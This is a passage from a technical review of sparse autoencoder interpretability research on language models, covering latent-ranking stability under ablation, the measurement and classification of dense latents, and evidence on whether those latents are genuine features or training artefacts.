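The rankings by zeroing cover every working latent. The comparison of training objectives ranked only 1,500 per SAE, so some of its figures differ.

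Exclusion brings agreement close to what PC1 bypass achieves, without retraining. It also changes how large the effects appear. In GPT-2, the average rise in loss from deleting one top-50 latent falls from 0.097 to 0.013 nats.

The new ranking is more useful for steering in some models. Delisle and Tan chose five latents from each top 50 and edited their activations to make the model prefer "is" over "are", or the reverse. With the original ranking, the edits never succeeded in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. With the new ranking, they succeeded 9, 32 and 4 percent of the time, respectively. In Gemma-2-2B, whose top latents were already stable, the edits succeeded about 65 percent of the time with either ranking.

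A squared cosine of 0.01 corresponds to an angle of about 84 degrees, so the cutoff removes even latents that are almost perpendicular to PC1. In a model with thousands of coordinates, a random direction is almost never that close to PC1. In Pythia-70M, which has 512 coordinates, about 2 percent of random directions are. The cutoff removed 3.9 percent of that model's latents, and some of those were probably unrelated to the spike. It also removes any latent that points almost exactly along PC1, and such latents recurred in every run. Reports should therefore list the excluded latents separately and give the effect of removing them as a group.

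If the spike occurs only at the first position, an even simpler option is to leave that position out of the loss used to rank latents. When Delisle and Tan did this, agreement on GPT-2's top 50 latents rose to 70 percent. This is unlikely to be enough for models like Qwen-2.5-7B, which have huge-norm tokens at later positions.

### How much depends on the ablation method

Setting a latent to zero may put the SAE's output in a state that never occurs naturally. Resample ablation instead replaces the latent's activation with one it takes elsewhere. Delisle and Tan first drew replacements from the activations at every token, including zeros. With this method, only 4 percent of GPT-2's top 50 latents recurred, about the same as with zeroing.

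They then drew only positive values and used them only where the latent was already firing. The table's resampled column shows the results. The instability disappeared in GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, shrank in Qwen-2.5-7B and Pythia-160M, and remained severe in Pythia-1.4B. This is probably because GPT-2's spike is nearly the same in every text, so a value drawn from another text almost preserves the cancellation. Pythia's huge-norm tokens, by contrast, occur at several positions. Consistent with this, drawing replacements from similar positions raised agreement from 50.5 to 75 percent in Pythia-160M and from 27.5 to 42.5 percent in Pythia-1.4B.

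Zeroing therefore exaggerates the problem in some models, but it does not create it in all of them. Multiplying each activation by its gradient estimates importance more quickly but can be worse. In Gemma-2-9B, only 16 percent of the top 50 latents by that estimate recurred, compared with 92 percent by zeroing. Bypassing PC1 raised the 16 percent only to 46.5 percent, so PC1 is not the whole cause there.

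Latents with similar decoder directions can have different effects. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tested 640 latents in each of three settings with image models. Only 50, 211 and 368 of them had matches in all four other SAEs that reproduced the effect of ablation. Delisle and Tan's steering edits transferred much better. Replacing the selected latents with their matches from another run changed success rates by less than half a percentage point. Anyone who relies on a particular latent should repeat the intervention with its match, as both experiments did.

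### A reporting checklist

A report on an SAE should state:

1. Which tokens the evaluation included, with any numerical norm cutoff and the percentage of tokens it removed. If the training data followed a different rule, give that too.
2. The context length, and whether sequences join several documents.
3. Whether the tokenizer added BOS, and on which side it padded.
4. How the developers centred and scaled the activations, and whether the FVU is in the original or the scaled units.
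5. Total FVU, content FVU and PC1's share of the variance, all on the same tokens, with the formula.
6. The median per-token error outside PC1.
7. The language model's loss with and without splicing, and the percentage of tokens that kept their original activations.
8. For any ranking of latents, the ablation method, the cutoff for alignment with PC1, and the percentage of top latents that recur under another seed.

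The last item requires training at least two SAEs, which may take too much compute for a large suite. Training a single pair at one layer would still show whether the ranking method is stable on that model. Users of a released SAE with only one seed can apply the PC1 cutoff, since it requires only the decoder weights and a sample of activations.

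## Finding dense latents and working out what they track

Finding an SAE's dense latents only requires counting how often each latent fires. Working out what they respond to is harder, because reading the contexts that activate a latent reveals little when it fires on a third of all tokens. The most useful tests compare the latent's direction or activations with something known, such as a token's position or the words the model is about to predict.

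### Measuring density

Measuring density takes one run of the language model and the SAE over a sample of text. With 100,000 independent tokens, an estimate near 0.1 has a standard error of about 0.001. But neighbouring tokens are not independent, and some dense latents fire in long runs. If a latent's runs average 20 tokens, the standard error is closer to 0.006. That is still precise enough to find dense latents, provided the sample covers many documents. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues used 100 million tokens for the SAEs they trained themselves.

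The densities must sum to L0, so adding them up is a quick check for errors. Delisle and Tan report that their original code counted firings over 106,496 tokens but divided by 100,000, which made every density 6.5 percent too high. In a TopK SAE with k = 64, this error would make the densities sum to about 68, even though at most 64 latents can fire on each token.

The density count should use the same token mask as the SAE's training data. Padding can distort the count most. If passages average 77 tokens in a 128-token window, 40 percent of the positions are padding, and any latent that fires on padding will have a measured density of at least 0.4. One BOS token per passage can add only about 0.01.

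A latent's density also depends on the text it is measured on, so the sample should resemble the training data. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) describes a GPT-2 latent for French loan words that is sparse on English web text but fires widely on French Wikipedia.

The usual density threshold is 0.1, but Sun and colleagues also counted latents above 0.05, 0.2 and 0.3. Using several thresholds shows whether a change in the count comes from latents near the cutoff or from very dense ones. A histogram of densities should have a logarithmic horizontal axis, because on a linear one nearly every latent falls into the first bar. Gao and colleagues found that the logarithm of density roughly follows a bell curve, so an unusual group of dense latents should appear as a bump or a long tail on the right.

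A few dense latents can use a disproportionate share of the sparsity budget. Twenty latents with a density of 0.4 take up 8 of the 64 active slots on an average token, although they make up only about 0.1 percent of a dictionary with 16,384 latents.

Sometimes the histogram shows that the whole SAE is dense, which makes it pointless to interpret the dense latents one by one. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports a JumpReLU SAE for Pythia in which 10.18 percent of latents fired on more than 90 percent of tokens, counting only activations above 0.01. With 16,384 latents, that would mean an L0 of at least 1,500. A similar problem can arise when k is large compared with the number of coordinates in the activations. GPT-2's activations have 768 coordinates, and Gao and colleagues began to see solutions with many dense latents at k = 256, with a much stronger effect at k = 512. An SAE with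 that many active latents can do well by learning the directions with the most variance and using them on most tokens, much as principal component analysis (PCA) would.

### A first-token latent that looks dense

Gao and colleagues inspected the densest latents by hand in 2024, using SAEs with different settings for layer 8 of GPT-2. The same few kept appearing:

| What the latent responds to | Approximate density |
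|---|---|
| Later positions in the context, increasingly | 0.40 |
| Earlier positions, increasingly, except the first | 0.35 |
| The first token | 0.30 |
| Repetitive text, such as lists of dates or chess moves | 0.20 |

The first two follow a signal that is present at every position, so their high density makes sense. The third is stranger because these SAEs used contexts of 64 tokens, so the first position makes up only 1.6 percent of the data. About 95 percent of the latent's firings must therefore occur at other positions.

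The strength of the firings explains the discrepancy. At the first token, the activation is nearly always between 14.6 and 14.8. At later tokens it is much smaller, and Gao and colleagues found no pattern in where these weaker firings occur. They suspected interference, meaning that other activation vectors happen to overlap slightly with the first-token direction.

GPT-2's first token is its main attention sink and has a very large norm, so this latent is sink-related. It only looks dense because density counts a barely positive activation the same as the largest one. If the weak activations had a typical strength of 1, the first position would account for 92 percent of the latent's total squared activation.

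Recounting with a cutoff at a tenth of the latent's peak activation would reveal this. In the same example, the density would fall from 0.30 to 0.016, which is exactly one firing per context. A latent whose activation rises gradually with position would keep much more of its density. Plotting the average activation at each position also distinguishes the two cases. Excluding the first position from the count would not reveal the problem, because the density would fall only to about 0.29.

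How a dictionary represents the first token also depends on preprocessing. Gao and colleagues normalised each activation vector, and their SAEs needed one first-token latent, or sometimes two. Delisle and Tan did not normalise the vectors in their standard GPT-2 SAEs. On tokens with huge norms, about 63 of the 64 active latents in those SAEs had directions at least slightly aligned with PC1.

### Opposite pairs

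Gao and colleagues also noticed that the densest latents often included two with nearly opposite decoder directions. Sun and colleagues measured this with an antipodality score. For latent i, with encoder direction eᵢ and decoder direction dᵢ, the score is

sᵢ = max over j ≠ i of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) × cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

If another latent points the opposite way in both the encoder and the decoder, both cosines are close to −1 and their product is close to 1. Two nearly identical latents would also score close to 1, so the signs of the cosines need checking. Sun and colleagues checked them and found that only opposite pairs scored near 1.

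The score rises strongly with density. In layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, most dense latents scored above 0.9, especially those with densities above 0.3. The same trend appeared in a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 16 and in TopK SAEs for GPT-2 and Gemma, so the trend does not depend on one model or activation function.

Dorrell gives a mathematical reason for the pairs. Consider a quantity that varies along a single line, and an SAE with an L1 penalty so small that reconstruction is almost perfect. If the SAE's offset is c, the penalty for representing a value x is proportional to |x − c|. The average of |x − c| is smallest when c is the median of x. There are then two cases:

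1. If x sits at its minimum on more than half of the tokens, the median equals the minimum. All the other values lie on one side of it, so one latent is enough, and it fires on less than half of the tokens.
2. Otherwise, there are values on both sides of the median, so the SAE needs two opposite latents, each of which fires on at most half of the tokens.

This fits the range of 10 to 50 percent that researchers usually report for dense latents. But the proof covers only one-dimensional data and an L1 penalty, and trained SAEs can exceed the limit. The Pythia SAE has latents that fire on more than 90 percent of tokens.

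*AbsTopK* (2025) proposes an SAE whose activations can be negative, so one latent can represent both directions along a line. If an ordinary SAE uses two latents for those directions, with densities of 0.30 and 0.35, and they never fire together, the single latent would have a density of 0.65. There would be one fewer dense latent even though the SAE represented the same information, so counts from the two designs are not comparable.

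Once a pair is known, it is best studied as one signed quantity, one latent's activation minus the other's. Otherwise, a researcher may look for separate meanings in two ends of the same scale.

### Tests for what a latent tracks

Sun and colleagues used the antipodality score to describe the geometry of dense latents and used other tests to sort them into six classes. The table lists the tests in a convenient order, with steering last because it requires generating text.

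| Test | What to calculate | Cutoff | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite partner | Antipodality score | None | Any |
| PC1 | Cosine similarity with PC1 | 0.75 | PCA |
| Position | Rank correlation with distance from the sequence start, last newline or last period | 0.4, either sign | Position |
| Unembedding | Share of the encoder direction's length in the last ten singular directions | 0.2 | Nullspace |
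| Next letter | Share of the 100 most promoted or suppressed tokens with the same first letter | 90 percent | Alphabet |
| Part of speech | Accuracy of predicting firing from word type, measured by AUC | 0.75 | Meaningful-word |
| Steering | Share of changed verdicts that move in the intended direction | 0.75 | Context-binding |

Sun and colleagues chose the cutoffs to illustrate the classes and did not expect the tests to be perfect. When a latent passed two tests, they assigned it to the class whose test they trusted more. Position in the context had the highest priority, and meaningful-word and PCA had the lowest. Recording all the scores for each latent is safer than recording only the final label, since the label can hide a second good match.

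### Early layers: position and word type

Position latents track a token's distance from the start of the context, paragraph or sentence. To find them, Sun and colleagues ran Gemma 2 2B on 5,000 contexts of 1,024 tokens each. They projected each activation vector onto the latent's decoder direction, then used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how consistently the projection rose or fell with each of these distances. They used the projection because the direction may carry position information even when the latent is below its firing threshold.

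Sentence and paragraph latents were most common before layer 10, while latents for position in the context appeared throughout the model. Newlines and periods are only rough markers of structure, so Sun and colleagues inserted extra newlines into a text. A paragraph latent in layer 5 did not respond to them, which suggests that it tracks real paragraph breaks. Sentence and paragraph latents are still hard to tell apart, because a token far from the last newline also tends to be far from the last period.

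The correlation test can't detect a latent that tracks only the first token. If the projection were high at the first position and constant at all others, its rank correlation with position would be only about 0.05 in a 1,024-token context. Detecting a first-token latent therefore requires the plot of activation by position.

Position is a plausible dense feature because it exists at every token and often helps with prediction. For example, a model needs a rough measure of how long the current sentence is so far to predict whether a period is likely.

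Sun and colleagues tested how well a word's part of speech predicts whether a latent fires. They used activations on about 200,000 tokens from the Brown Corpus, a collection of English text with a part-of-speech label on every word, and measured prediction by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most narrow categories, such as verbs or prepositions, predicted poorly. A combined category of "meaningful words" (nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) gave an AUC of about 0.8 for many dense latents. These meaningful-word latents are most common in early layers.

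That figure is weaker evidence than it may seem. When both the category and the firing are yes-or-no variables,

AUC = ½ × (share of firing tokens in the category + share of silent tokens outside it)

Suppose that half of all tokens are meaningful words, and that a latent fires on 12 percent of tokens, all of them meaningful words. The share of meaningful words among tokens where it fires is 1, and the share of other tokens among those where it doesn't fire is 0.57. The AUC is the average of these two shares, 0.78. The latent passes the test even though it doesn't fire on about three quarters of meaningful words. Reporting the share of meaningful words on which it fires would reveal this.

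In layer 2, one latent fires on words that carry much of the meaning, while its partner fires on proper nouns and function words such as "the" and "in". A latent in layer 3 fires mainly on proper nouns. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) describes the relationship between latents and linguistic categories as still unclear, and warns that a classifier's success does not show how an SAE organises the information.

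### Middle layers: context-binding latents

Some latents in the middle layers fire on long stretches of text, in a pattern that token position cannot explain. A simple way to find them is to divide a latent's average run length by the length expected if it fired at random, which is 1 / (1 − p) for density p. At a density of 0.3, random runs would average 1.4 tokens.

These latents seem to have precise meanings within a document, but the meanings change between documents. In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, one latent of a pair fired on facts about a casino and the other on the search for a buyer. In another text, the same two latents separated healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues suggest that the direction works like a temporary label that the model attaches to whichever topic is active.

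They tested this by steering:

1. They gave the model a passage of at least 400 tokens and collected the phrases on which each latent in the pair fired for at least five tokens in a row.
2. The model continued the passage without steering. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether the continuation was closer to the first latent's phrases, closer to the second's, or unclear.
3. They removed both latents' directions from the activations and added one back at twice the strength that it had reached in the passage. The model wrote a new continuation, and the judge compared it with the same phrases.
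4. They counted how often a changed verdict moved towards the latent that they had amplified.

If steering only disturbed the text at random, about half of the changes would be in the intended direction. For two of the pairs in layers 12 and 13, the shares were 76.5 and 81.5 percent. Sun and colleagues required at least 40 changed verdicts for each pair, and with 40, a share of 75 percent is about three standard errors above one half. These directions therefore probably influence the topic.

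The evidence that the meaning depends on context is less direct. Sun and colleagues also asked the judge to compare the steered continuations with phrases that had activated the same latents in other documents. Across 11 pairs, the average share of "unclear" verdicts rose from 4 percent to 69 percent. We would expect this if the latents had no fixed topic, but a continuation about a casino would rarely resemble phrases from unrelated documents even if the latent represented something general, such as the main subject of a passage.

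Sun and colleagues accept that they can't rule out a general but abstract feature. When they asked a language model to explain one such latent using examples from a single document, it gave answers such as a particular band or book series. With examples from several documents, it gave vague answers such as "a specific, named concept". Repeating the steering test with ordinary sparse latents would help by showing how much the "unclear" share rises for latents whose meaning does not change.

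### Last layers: entropy and first letters

Near the end of the model, many dense latents affect the output directly. The unembedding matrix converts the final residual stream vector into logits, the scores for each possible next token. A singular value decomposition of this matrix ranks directions in the residual stream by how strongly they affect the logits. The lowest-ranked directions have almost no direct effect and together span an approximate nullspace.

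To find latents in this space, calculate the share of the encoder direction's length that lies in the last ten directions u₁ to u₁₀:

α = √((u₁ · eᵢ)² + … + (u₁₀ · eᵢ)²) / ‖eᵢ‖

A random direction in Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 coordinates, would have an α of about 0.07. In the Gemma Scope SAE for layer 25, Sun and colleagues found that only 0.4 percent of latents had an α above 0.2. Three quarters of those latents were dense, and these made up 40 percent of all the dense latents in the SAE.

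A direction that barely affects the logits can still change the model's confidence through normalisation. Gemma's final normalisation step, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates. Let the vector be r + n, where n lies in the nullspace and r is the rest. Then

logits ≈ W r / rms(r + n)

where W is the unembedding matrix. If n is as long as r and at right angles to it, every logit is 29 percent smaller than it would be without n. Smaller logits make the probabilities more even, which means higher entropy and a less confident prediction.

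Sun and colleagues tested this on 10,000 tokens by setting the residual stream's component along a latent's decoder direction to a constant. This changed the entropy much more for some nullspace latents than for 50 randomly chosen latents. The effect was strongest for one opposite pair, whose combined activation also correlated closely with the model's entropy. Removing the pair's direction lowered the entropy, as the formula predicts. The effect shrank substantially when they repeated the test with the RMSNorm divisor frozen at its original value. This is the best causal evidence for any of the six classes, because it tests both the effect and the mechanism.

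Some nullspace latents, however, had almost no effect on entropy. Sun and colleagues suggest that these might instead carry a signal related to attention sinks. Comparing these latents' activations on huge-norm and ordinary tokens could help test this.

Alphabet latents promote or suppress tokens that begin with the same letter. One can find them by multiplying each latent's decoder direction by the unembedding matrix and listing the 100 tokens with the largest positive effects and the 100 with the largest negative effects. For 114 latents in layer 25, at least 90 tokens in one of these lists began with the same letter. Of these latents, 21 were dense, which is about 20 percent of the layer's dense latents. The layer therefore has roughly 105 dense latents, which together use more than 10 active slots on an average token.

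The other 93 alphabet latents were not dense. Many letters had several latents, some for the letter in general and others for a longer prefix:

| Tokens affected | Density | Share of the top 100 with that first letter |
|---|---|---|
| T | 0.16 | 99% |
| M | 0.15 | 97% |
| U | 0.11 | 93% |
| B, mostly followed by R | 0.006 | 91% |
| S, mostly followed by L | 0.006 | 95% |

The test shows how a latent affects the output but not when it fires. The latent for R has a density of 0.16, but far fewer than 16 percent of English words begin with R, so it must often fire when the next word begins with another letter. Comparing its activation with the actual first letter of the next word, and with the probability the model assigns to R, would show whether it fires only when R is likely or also when R is unlikely.

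### PCA latents and changes across layers

The PCA class consists of the pair of opposite latents in each layer that reconstructs most of the first principal component (PC1). The workshop abstract *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents* describes dense latents generally as aligned with the main directions of variance. Sun and colleagues' fuller measurements support this only for that pair, since the other dense latents lay mostly outside the space spanned by the first five principal components. Changing L0 or the dictionary size in layer 12 neither removed the PC1 latents nor added many more.

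The label "PCA" describes the direction of these latents, not their meaning. Sun and colleagues could not readily interpret these latents, which did not fit any of the other five classes. Because PC1 depends on which tokens are included, this test should calculate PC1 on the same tokens as the SAE's training data.

The number of dense latents also changes with depth. In layers 0 to 4, Sun and colleagues found brief increases in the number of latents just above the thresholds of 0.05 and 0.1, mostly latents related to parts of speech. The increases disappeared at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.3, so Sun and colleagues attribute them to variation between SAE training runs. The share of dense latents was stable from layer 5 to layer 23 and rose in the last two layers, where the nullspace and alphabet latents appear.

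The directions of dense latents also change across layers. Sun and colleagues measured the angles between the spaces spanned by each layer's latents with densities above 0.2. Layers 0 to 4 shared similar directions, layers 10 to 22 shared a different set, and the last few layers differed from both. For any two layers, the spaces spanned by 100 random sparse latents were almost at right angles, so the similarity between dense spaces in neighbouring layers is not a general property of the SAEs.

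### The dense latents that remain unexplained

Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense latents they studied. The last layers seem better understood than the rest, since the nullspace and alphabet classes could together cover up to 60 percent of the dense latents in layer 25. The share is lower if some latents belong to both classes. Nearly all of the classification comes from one model and one collection of JumpReLU SAEs, with a single dictionary size and sparsity setting for each layer.

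More tests would probably explain some of the remaining dense latents. The workshop abstract *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* mentions latents that fire on topic sentences and numerical data, which are not separate classes in the later taxonomy. It also reports that dense latents are unusually similar to the SAE's bias vector, and Sun and colleagues found a group with the same property. Some of these may be adjusting the average activation rather than detecting anything in the text. Comparing each dense latent's decoder direction with the bias is a quick check.

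Other latents may have no simple explanation on their own. Because dense latents often fire together, an SAE can reconstruct the same activations with mixtures of the model's real features. For example, a latent might combine sentence position with paragraph position and correlate only moderately with each. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that SAEs trained from different random seeds find the same dense space but divide it into different latents. When a dense latent passes none of the tests, regressing the measured quantity on all the dense latents together can show whether the information is present in a mixed form.

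## Judging whether dense latents are features or training failures

A dense latent could reflect something in the language model or a fault in the SAE. Sun and colleagues argue that dense latents represent signals present in the model's activations on a large share of tokens. Gao and colleagues suspected that some dense latents result from failed optimization. Other evidence against dense latents comes from how their number varies with the type of SAE, how hard they are to interpret, and what happens when L0 is wrong. Sun and colleagues cite Brian Chen and Josh Batson's *Interpretable Dense Features* (2025) among the earlier works that left the question open.

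There is good evidence, at least in one layer of one model, that the activations contain a dense signal. The claim that an individual dense latent corresponds to something the model computes needs separate evidence, and that evidence is much weaker.

### Do opposite latents cancel each other's errors?

Among the densest latents in GPT-2, the first-token latent and the repetition latent always seemed to have an opposite. The less dense latent of each pair looked uninterpretable, and Gao and colleagues suspected that it existed to cancel spurious activations of the denser one.

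Suppose the repetition latent wrongly fires with strength 2 on a token in ordinary prose. If its opposite also fires there with strength 2, their contributions cancel. The SAE would then use two of its active slots without changing the reconstruction, which would be a clear fault.

Cancellation requires both latents to fire on the same token, but *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that most dense latents have an opposite partner that never fires on the same token as they do. The high antipodality scores measured by Sun and colleagues also count against cancellation, because a high score requires both the encoder and decoder directions to be opposite. In a TopK SAE without an encoder bias, two latents with exactly opposite encoder directions have pre-activations of opposite sign on every token, so at most one of them can fire.

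The conjecture could still be right about some pairs in GPT-2, since Gao and colleagues describe only the decoder directions. Two latents with opposite decoder directions could fire together if their encoder directions are unrelated. Counting the tokens on which both are active would show whether a given pair does. If so, cancellation would make their combined contribution much smaller than either one alone.

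A simpler explanation for why the less dense latent looks uninterpretable is that it fires on texts that don't resemble each other. If a pair represents how repetitive the text is, one latent fires on lists and repeated phrases, which look alike. The other fires when repetitiveness is below the SAE's offset, and such texts may have nothing else in common. A reader would see no pattern in them, even though both latents represent the same quantity.

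Training settings can produce dense latents, as Gao and colleagues found in GPT-2 at k = 512. Those latents were harder to interpret. Removing a single one no longer had a sparse effect on the model's output, and adding latents to the dictionary did much less to reduce the error. The language model was the same throughout, so the number of dense latents depends on the SAE's settings as well as on the model.

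### Differences between types of SAE

In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) compared TopK, JumpReLU and Gated SAEs on three layers of Gemma 2 9B. Each SAE had about 131,000 latents and was trained on 8 billion tokens. They measured latent densities on 10,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, excluding special tokens.

TopK and JumpReLU SAEs consistently had more latents with densities above 10 percent than Gated SAEs. With a threshold of 1 percent, the difference between JumpReLU and Gated SAEs disappeared or reversed. This is because, in histograms for SAEs with an L0 of about 70, the TopK and JumpReLU SAEs had a small separate group of very dense latents, while the Gated SAEs had more latents with densities between 1 and 10 percent.

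Gated and JumpReLU SAEs can compute the same functions if the two parts of the Gated encoder share weights, but their training losses differ. JumpReLU's penalty adds a fixed amount to the loss each time a latent fires, however strongly, while the Gated penalty grows with the score that determines whether the latent fires. A Gated SAE therefore incurs a relatively large penalty for using one latent to represent a signal that is large on many tokens.

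All three SAE types were trained on activations from the same model, so the comparison does not show which type represents them correctly. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs might create dense latents that correspond to nothing in the model. Or Gated SAEs might leave out a dense signal or divide it among several latents of moderate density. Such a division would explain their extra latents with densities between 1 and 10 percent.

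Rajamanoharan and colleagues also found that JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations better than Gated SAEs at the same L0. They suggest that Gated SAEs may reconstruct activations nearly as well as is possible without dense latents. If so, dense latents account for some of JumpReLU's advantage, which would be unlikely if they were only noise.

A direct test would measure how much of the variance a Gated SAE reconstructs within the subspace spanned by a TopK SAE's dense latents. A low share would mean that the Gated SAE omits the dense signal, while a high share would mean that it represents the signal with sparser latents.

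### Is a latent that is hard to interpret a failure?

Rajamanoharan and colleagues also say that dense JumpReLU latents tend to be less interpretable, though the problem lessens as the SAE becomes sparser. They cite a similar finding for TopK SAEs from Hoagy Cunningham and Tom Conerly's comparison of SAE types, published in June 2024 on Transformer Circuits, Anthropic's interpretability site. Cunningham and Conerly also confirmed that TopK and Gated SAEs balance L0 and reconstruction error better than SAEs with an L1 penalty.

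*Jumping Ahead* found the three types of SAE about equally interpretable, but its studies hardly tested dense latents. Five people rated 405 latents in total, chosen at random from 81 SAEs. Fewer than 0.06 percent of the latents in any SAE were dense, so the expected number of dense latents in the sample was below 0.25. An automated study scored 1,000 latents per SAE, which would include fewer than one dense latent on average.

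Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind make the related criticism that the average score of uniformly sampled latents can be misleading, because it barely penalises an SAE for having latents that are frequent but hard to interpret. In an SAE with 131,000 latents and an L0 of 100, 0.06 percent of the latents (about 79) would account for at least about 8 percent of all firings if each had a density of at least 0.1. They explored weighting each latent's score by how often it fires, which would give frequent latents much more influence on the average.

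Even a fair sample would show only that dense latents are hard to interpret, which is weak evidence that they are training failures. Some nullspace latents affect Gemma's confidence, for example, but Sun and colleagues found them hard to interpret from the contexts in which they fire, and the tokens they promote are mostly meaningless. An interpretability score based on example contexts could easily have led researchers to class them as failures.

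A high score for an automatic explanation is also poor evidence that the latent is a feature of a trained model. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* describes SAEs trained on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Automatic explanations of their latents could still score well, but few of those latents recurred when the SAE's random seed changed.

A commenter on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, a 2025 post about a training penalty, applies the same concern to dense latents. The commenter notes that they might be basis directions of a dense subspace, which would make them fire often and hard to interpret. Splitting them into rarer latents could then raise interpretability scores while making the SAE a worse description of the model.

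### Can the wrong L0 produce bad dense latents?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, used artificial activations with known features to test what happens when L0 differs from the number of active features. In the first experiment, each 20-dimensional activation was a sum of up to five orthogonal features. Each feature was active on 40 percent of samples, so the true L0 was 2. One feature, f₀, was positively correlated with the other four.

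With L0 set to 2, a BatchTopK SAE learned all five features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then started another SAE from the correct solution but set L0 to 1.8. Training added part of f₀ to the latents for the other four features, which moved them away from their correct directions. When they made the correlations negative, training subtracted part of f₀ instead.

The loss causes this because, when two features often occur together and the SAE has too few active latents to represent both, a latent that mixes them gives a smaller average error than a latent for one. In a larger experiment with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso limited both a trained SAE and the correct SAE to an L0 of 5. The trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct one, so its wrong latents were not the result of poor optimisation.

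These experiments are also evidence that an SAE can learn dense features correctly. All five features in the first experiment were dense by the usual threshold of 0.1. In the larger experiment, the features' probability of being active fell evenly from 0.345 for the first to 0.05 for the last, so 41 of the 50 were dense. With the right L0, the SAE still recovered every feature. An L0 of 5 damaged every latent, especially those for the most frequent features. An L0 of 18 also mixed features in some latents but left many correct.

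Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. Sparse probing worked best at an L0 of about 200, while many released SAEs have an L0 below 100. If an L0 of 200 is close to correct for these models, the dense latents in sparser SAEs may be mixtures of correlated features.

Feature mixing would explain why a dense latent doesn't match any one feature, but not why it is dense. In the comparison on Gemma 2 9B, the share of dense latents fell close to zero in the sparsest SAEs, so setting L0 too low does not seem to increase their number. Mixing also doesn't explain why Rajamanoharan and colleagues found dense latents easier to interpret in sparser SAEs. One possibility is that only the most useful dense latents remain when few latents can be active at once.

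Researchers can check whether a dense latent results from a badly chosen L0 by training SAEs with several values of L0, such as 50, 100, 200 and 400, and matching their dense latents by decoder direction. A latent whose direction changes steadily as L0 rises probably mixes features at some settings. One that keeps its direction is less likely to result from a badly chosen L0.

### Removing the dense subspace

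The best evidence that the activations contain a dense signal is a removal experiment by Sun and colleagues on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B:

1. They trained a TopK SAE on one billion tokens and found its dense latents.
2. They removed the subspace spanned by those latents from every activation.
3. They trained a new SAE on what remained.
4. For comparison, they removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of latents that were not dense and trained a third SAE.

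If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the dense subspace, the second step replaces each activation x with

x′ = x − UUᵀx

With both 16,384 and 32,768 latents, the new SAE had far fewer dense latents than either the original or the comparison SAE. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an earlier workshop version of the work, reports that no new dense latents appeared after removal.

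TopK training fixes the number of active latents at k, so removing the dense subspace freed the slots that dense latents had used. The new SAE could have filled them with other dense latents but mostly used sparse ones. TopK training therefore does not produce dense latents on all data, and something specific to the removed subspace must lead to them.

The comparison doesn't rule out that removing any subspace with as much variance as the dense one would give the same result. Dense latents often come in opposite pairs, so 100 of them might span only about 50 dimensions, while 100 sparse latents would span close to 100. Removing the sparse subspace may therefore remove more dimensions but less variance. A further comparison could test this by removing another subspace with the same dimension and variance as the dense one.

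A bigger limitation is that the experiment can't show whether the original latents were features. Suppose the model has 100 unrelated sparse features, each active on 1 percent of tokens, whose directions all share a small component along v. On 63 percent of tokens (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), at least one of these features is active. An SAE without enough latents for all 100 might use one latent along v to represent this shared component, and that latent could have a density of up to 0.63. Removing v from the activations would leave the latent with nothing to represent, so it would disappear, as in the experiment, even though the model had no dense feature.

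In Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 SAEs, the latents that jointly reconstruct PC1 are arbitrary, but they reflect a real signal. The model depends on the spike, but each training run divides it among latents differently, and removing the spike from the input eliminated most of that instability. Many of these latents are sparse, so they are not direct evidence about dense latents. They do show that a set of latents can disappear when a researcher removes a direction, even if no single latent in the set is a unit of the model.

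As further evidence that dense latents are features, Sun and colleagues report that the number of them in their SAEs levelled off within about 100,000 steps, so they are not a sign that training stopped too early. But faulty latents can also persist. According to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, the share of latents that almost never recur in other runs levelled off at about 8 percent after 10 billion tokens. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's first experiment, training with too low an L0 moved the SAE away from the correct answer, and more training cannot fix this because the problem comes from the loss.

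The choice of layer also limits the result. Layer 25 is the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, and its dense latents differ in kind from those in the middle layers, so repeating the experiment at layer 12 would test a different set.

### What recurs between training runs

*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* compared training seeds and found that the dense subspace recurred across them but the individual latents did not. This supports the claim that the activations contain a dense signal, but also suggests that many dense latents are arbitrary ways of dividing it.

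*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, published in June 2026, shows how this can happen using artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features could point in any direction, while the other 20 all lay in one plane. TopK SAEs trained from different seeds found nearly all of the 80 each time, but a latent for one of the 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time. The SAEs could represent the plane well with many different sets of directions.

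Its results on GPT-2 are less relevant to dense latents. The latents that failed to recur were active on an average of 0.18 percent of tokens, compared with 0.44 percent for those that recurred almost every time. The shared subspace also had an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500 out of 768. A random direction would have about 60 percent of its squared length in a subspace of that size, so some agreement between runs is expected by chance. The roughly 105 dense latents in layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B span at most about 105 of 2,304 dimensions. A subspace of that size would contain less than 5 percent of a random direction's squared length, so strong overlap between runs there would be much harder to explain by chance.

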